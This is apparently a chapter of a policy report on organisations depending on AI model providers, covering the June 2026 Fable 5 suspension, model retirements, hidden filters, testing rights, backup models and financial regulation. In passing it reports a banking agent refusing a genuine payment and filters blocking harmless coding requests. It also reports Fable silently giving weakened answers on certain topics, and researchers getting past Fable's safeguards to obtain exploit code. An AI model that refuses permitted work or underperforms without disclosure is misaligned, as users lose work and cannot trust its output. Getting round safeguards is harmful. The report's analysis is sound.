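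Strict rules can also block legitimate actions. Yu and colleagues' banking agent could pay only people the customer had named or paid before, so it refused to pay a genuine bill when the account number appeared only on the bill. When it was not under attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the rules and 79.2% without them, but there were only 16 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. Such figures are hard to compare across studies because each study counts false alarms differently. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), for example, counts a request for clarification as a false alarm if the action was safe, though hospital staff might not mind answering a quick question.

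Companies can use both kinds of check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends letting a mechanical rejection override a model's approval, but never the reverse. In the hospital, a summary with an impossible dose would go to a doctor even if the judge model had approved it. A summary that passed every mechanical check would also go to a doctor if the judge found a problem in it.

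## Depending on a provider for access, versions and records

A hospital that rents both its summarising tool and its judge model can suddenly lose access to either. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer three days after launching them.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

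At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The law firm Steptoe explains that under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States access to a controlled product counts as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

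The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

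Software that called Fable directly got error messages, while Anthropic's own apps went back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working, so companies that had stayed on Opus 4.8 were unaffected. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the suspension mattered most to companies with AI built into their operations, especially if their software automatically adopted the newest model.

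On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day.

Fable now had a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. A company that had tested Fable on 10 June and resumed using it on 1 July was therefore using a somewhat different product under the same name.

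### Whether customers switched

There is little sign that many customers left because of the shutdown. Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that 6.1% of its customers that bought AI were paying for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January. However, most of that period came before the shutdown, and Fortune (2026), which reports the figures, suggests that interest in Kimi K3 may have contributed. An earlier Fortune article (2026) reports that Chinese companies already had the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a popular platform for accessing many models, in the week of the shutdown.

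Price is another explanation. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* describes businesses choosing cheaper models to control spending. Anthropic's Opus 5, which costs less than Fable, overtook it in business spending soon after launching in late July. Customers who moved from Fable to Opus 5 still depended on Anthropic.

The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reports that company boards began to seriously consider running models locally, though it calls the claim that everyone switched a wild overstatement. The shutdown probably changed companies' plans more than their purchases.

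### When the provider leaves

A provider can also drop a customer, the reverse of what happened in the Pentagon dispute. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX, which had just bought the coding tool Cursor, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not supply any new ones before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

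Within hours, Anthropic announced plans to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a news story carried by Euronext. OpenAI then let its deadline pass without cutting Cursor off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with stronger protections over how customers could use its models and their outputs (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)). Cursor's users kept their access after three months of uncertainty about whether they would lose it.

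Those users had no say in the contract that set their notice period. EU law lets cloud customers switch supplier on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days, and from January 2027 the old supplier will not be able to charge for this. But The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules do not protect a customer whose supplier withdraws. Nobody has yet ruled on whether they cover access to a model.

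### Changes behind the same name

Losing a model is at least easy to notice. A model that changes while the application keeps running can be harder to detect.

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it began automatically redirecting requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to its public changelog. A software company that hadn't read the changelog could have gone on believing that its product used the model it had tested. Returning an error instead would have been more disruptive but would have made the change obvious.

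On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". By mid-November, it was set to redirect requests for two of them to newer models from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro was a model from Google's Flash line, with different prices and behaviour.

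Performance can also change when the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It told users about this, and reversed it on 7 April after they objected.
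- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. This made the coding worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took over a week to find the cause. Weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction about length, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

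Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected. A company that builds its own application on the API therefore avoids some of these changes, but has to write and test the surrounding software itself.

### Safety tests on versions that no longer exist

Providers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, six months after it gave notice and sixteen months after the date on GPT-5's first version. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days after it gave notice and fourteen months after the date on that version. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Duke's security office spent four months reviewing the hospital's record-search tool. A customer that needed a review that long for each new model could run out of time before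 the old one is retired.

Companies between the provider and the user can remove a model before the provider retires it. GitHub (2026) dropped Claude Opus 4.5 from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September, nearly five months before Anthropic's retirement date. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gives 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Fable 5 on the T-Systems platform, although Anthropic will keep the model until at least June 2027. Users can also lose access to an open-weight model if someone else hosts it. Heroku, a cloud platform, gave a month's notice before removing nine open-weight models in July.

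| Company | Notice | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for most models, three for specialised ones, sometimes two weeks for previews | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | They fail |
| Google | Varies; 15 days for some video models in June 2026 | Some fail, and some go to a newer model |
| Heroku | One month for the nine open-weight models | They fail |

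OpenAI allows itself to move faster when safety or compliance requires it, and no notice period helped Anthropic's customers in June.

Retiring a model affects evidence as well as service. Suppose a patient sues in 2028 over a summary that a model wrote in 2026. The hospital may still have the summary and the notes, but if the provider has retired the model, nobody outside the company can run it again to see how often it made that kind of mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model prevents researchers from using it in comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has given no date.

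Fine-tuned models have the same problem, because when OpenAI retires a base model, every customer's fine-tuned version of it stops working too. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will not be able to start new training jobs on it. A hospital software company that had fine-tuned GPT-5 on its own examples would have less than four weeks after GPT-5's shutdown to start training a replacement on that service.

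Newer models may also lack settings that made tests easier to repeat. One is temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Testers often set it to zero to make answers vary less. Recent Claude models reject any change to it, and Google deprecated the setting in July.

### Filters, reasoning and records that customers cannot see

A customer can test a provider's filters but usually cannot read the rules behind them. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's cybersecurity filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than for any earlier model. This reduces the chance of missing a dangerous request, but a security firm can have legitimate work refused without knowing which words caused the refusal or whether the same request will work next week.

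When Fable launched, users could see when these filters had acted. But Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that when a filter caught requests about building advanced AI models, Fable gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document. After researchers protested, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. Jeremy Howard, who had warned in 2023 that providers would keep the best uses of AI for themselves, objected that Anthropic could still use its top model for this research while limiting everyone else.

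Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A test of 1,000 requests chosen at random from that traffic would have had a 74% chance of never triggering it. A company that works on AI models would have triggered it far more often, but might have concluded that Fable was simply bad at the task.

Providers can also hide a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed ChatGPT users a summary of the reasoning and withheld the full text. A customer investigating a wrong answer then has to work from the summary. Full access would help, although the reasoning a model writes down does not always reflect what led to its answer. The bug in Claude Code also shows why these records matter, because Claude kept working after losing its earlier reasoning and users saw only the odd choices that followed.

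Some missing records are easier for the customer to supply. After Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a log that recorded only the name of the requested model would have been wrong about which model answered. A more useful log would record the model that answered, the full prompt, the documents the model received, any filter that was triggered, and the version of the surrounding software. An application developer can keep most of this if the provider reports the model and the filter.

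Better records can conflict with privacy. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, but a hospital may not want a provider to hold patients' notes for that long.

### Terms that limit testing

To learn whether someone could trick its notes tool into revealing another patient's record, a hospital has to send the tool the kind of request an attacker would. Duke's testers did this with their own search tool. But a provider that monitors for attacks may mistake the test for one and cut off the service, so the hospital needs permission in advance.

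When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a way for researchers to report methods of getting around its cybersecurity filters through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws. This is useful for those filters, but it does not give a hospital a general right to attack its own application or publish what it finds. Even an invited evaluator can face limits, as Transluce does with OpenAI's unreleased models.

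A large customer can negotiate its contract. OpenAI typically writes custom contracts for partners of SpaceX's size, and a bank might obtain a right to test, longer notice and a record of every change. A small software company will usually have to accept the standard terms, so lawmakers may have to give it some of these rights if they want its tests to be independent of the provider.

### Keeping a version and testing the next one

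Many providers let customers pin a version by requesting a model by its exact name or date, so that an update does not replace it automatically. Pinning takes little effort and gives a customer time to test the next version. But the provider can still change its filters, as Fable's return showed, and pinning lasts only until the provider retires the model. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after that date.

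A company can also keep a version too long, as Epic did with the summariser at UC San Diego. A better policy is to pin a version, test its successors as they appear, and switch when one does better.

Retesting can take a lot of doctors' time. Suppose they check 800 summaries from each new version, at ten minutes each. That takes about 133 hours per version, or 400 hours a year if the model changes three times. Even then, the test could miss a fairly large change. If the old version made mistakes in 5% of summaries and the new one in 7%, the doctors would expect to find 40 and 56 mistakes, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital can learn more in the same hours by running both versions on the same patients' notes and including many cases that caused trouble before.

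Moving to a new model can bring higher prices as well as the cost of testing. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) compares the prices of OpenAI's old models with those of the recommended replacements. Replacing GPT-5 mini raises the price per million tokens from $0.25 to $1 for input and from $2 to $5 for output. If each summary needed 10,000 tokens of notes and 500 tokens of output, a million summaries would cost $12,500 instead of $3,500. With a smaller new model they would cost $1,250, but the hospital would have to check whether it was good enough.

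A provider can change its recommended replacement during the notice period. In mid-November, OpenAI suggested GPT-6.1 Sol as the successor to GPT-5, but by early December it suggested GPT-6.2 Sol. Some settings also differ, so software that sets reasoning to "minimal" needs editing before it works with the new models.

The provider may also supply the tools for retesting. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November, eleven days before GPT-5's shutdown, and told customers to move their tests to another product. A customer that had kept its test cases in ordinary files would have had much less to do.

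### A second provider or an open-weight model

An application that can switch to another provider's model will keep running through most failures at the first provider. The developer has to maintain two contracts and two sets of prompts, and test both models regularly, since an untested backup may fail when it is needed. Because different providers' models often make the same errors, adding a second provider improves the application's availability more than its accuracy.

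Having a second American provider may not protect access to the most capable models. During the shutdown, an administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). This hardly matters for ordinary work, because the government did not consider less capable models a threat. A hospital could have used dozens of other models to summarise notes, but a security team that needed Mythos for its hardest work might have had no alternative.

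A customer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It can log everything, attack the model in tests and rerun an old case years later. A government could still restrict the model's use.

The hardware needed varies widely by model. According to Kilo, which sells a coding tool and so has an interest in the subject, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and needs far more. Customers can rent that model for about $0.43 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5 at launch. However, customers who rent it depend on a host again.

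The customer also has to secure the machines, fix faults and supply its own filters, all of which the provider used to do. The filters matter because models such as Kimi K3 have weak safeguards. For many hospitals, a small open-weight model that can handle urgent summaries for a few days would be a more realistic backup than a full replacement.

### One policy across several models

A gateway is software that passes requests between a company's applications and the models they use. It can send a request to a second model when the first fails, apply the same filters to both and keep one log. After the June shutdown, another article from Digital Applied (2026) recommended this kind of routing, along with a chain of fallback models, a ready-to-run open-weight backup and a contract that lets the customer leave. The agency sells advice on such projects and offers no data on how well the combination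 works.

Some policies carry over easily between models. A rule that blocks payments above $1,000 works the same way whichever model requested the payment. Policies that depend on how a model writes or follows instructions are less portable. Anthropic found that each of its models behaves slightly differently, so it now tests every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model separately and limits changes meant for one model to that model. If a provider needs to do this for its own closely related models, a hospital moving from Claude to Gemini should expect to test and adjust its instructions too.

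Judge models have the same problem. Suppose a gateway sends a summary to a doctor whenever a judge scores it below 7 out of 10. The hospital chose that limit because it caught most of the first model's mistakes and few of its good summaries. The second model might write more briefly, so that the judge marks down many good summaries, or more fluently, so that bad ones pass. The hospital would need new data to know how many mistakes a limit of 7 now caught.

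A gateway adds its own failures. Suppose two providers are each available 99.5% of the time, fail independently, and sit behind a gateway that is available 99.9% of the time. One provider alone would be down for about 44 hours a year. The combination would be down for about 9 hours, nearly all because of the gateway. If the hospital lets applications bypass a broken gateway, they keep running but lose its checks.

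The company that sells the gateway is another supplier the customer depends on. It can read every request that passes through, raise its prices, retire models on its own schedule or go out of business. The same applies to companies that sell judge models, audit logs or certificates for agents' actions. A customer can limit the damage by insisting that it can export its rules, logs and test cases in a form other software can read, and by trying the export before signing a long contract.

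### How financial regulators treat critical suppliers

Banks faced similar problems with cloud computing before they used foundation models. Financial regulators responded by making each bank responsible for managing its suppliers, and in some places by supervising the most important suppliers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the firm inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for leaving that supplier. A bank that uses another company's model to decide on loans would probably have to meet these requirements, whoever supplies the model.

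European financial supervisors can also designate a technology supplier as critical to the whole sector. They can then demand information, inspect the company and recommend changes, with daily penalties if it does not cooperate. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon, supervisors can therefore examine Amazon, which hosts the model, but do not have the same direct power over Anthropic, which trained it.

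Britain has a similar scheme. Its rules took effect in January 2025 but bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it. The Treasury had designated no suppliers by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud companies. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets regulators examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. Whether the Act covers a model provider depends on what the provider does for the bank.

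These rules mostly concern security and continuity of service. They could require a bank to plan for a shutdown like the one in June, but a European supervisor could not have overruled the American order. The rules also do not set a standard for model accuracy, and they do not cover hospitals.

Direct supervision can find problems that a single customer's planning cannot. A bank might plan to switch to OpenAI's models if Anthropic's went offline, and that plan could work well in a test. But if most other banks had the same plan, they would all switch on the same day, and OpenAI might not have enough computing capacity to serve them. A supervisor that could see all the banks' plans and ask OpenAI about its spare capacity could find the problem beforehand.
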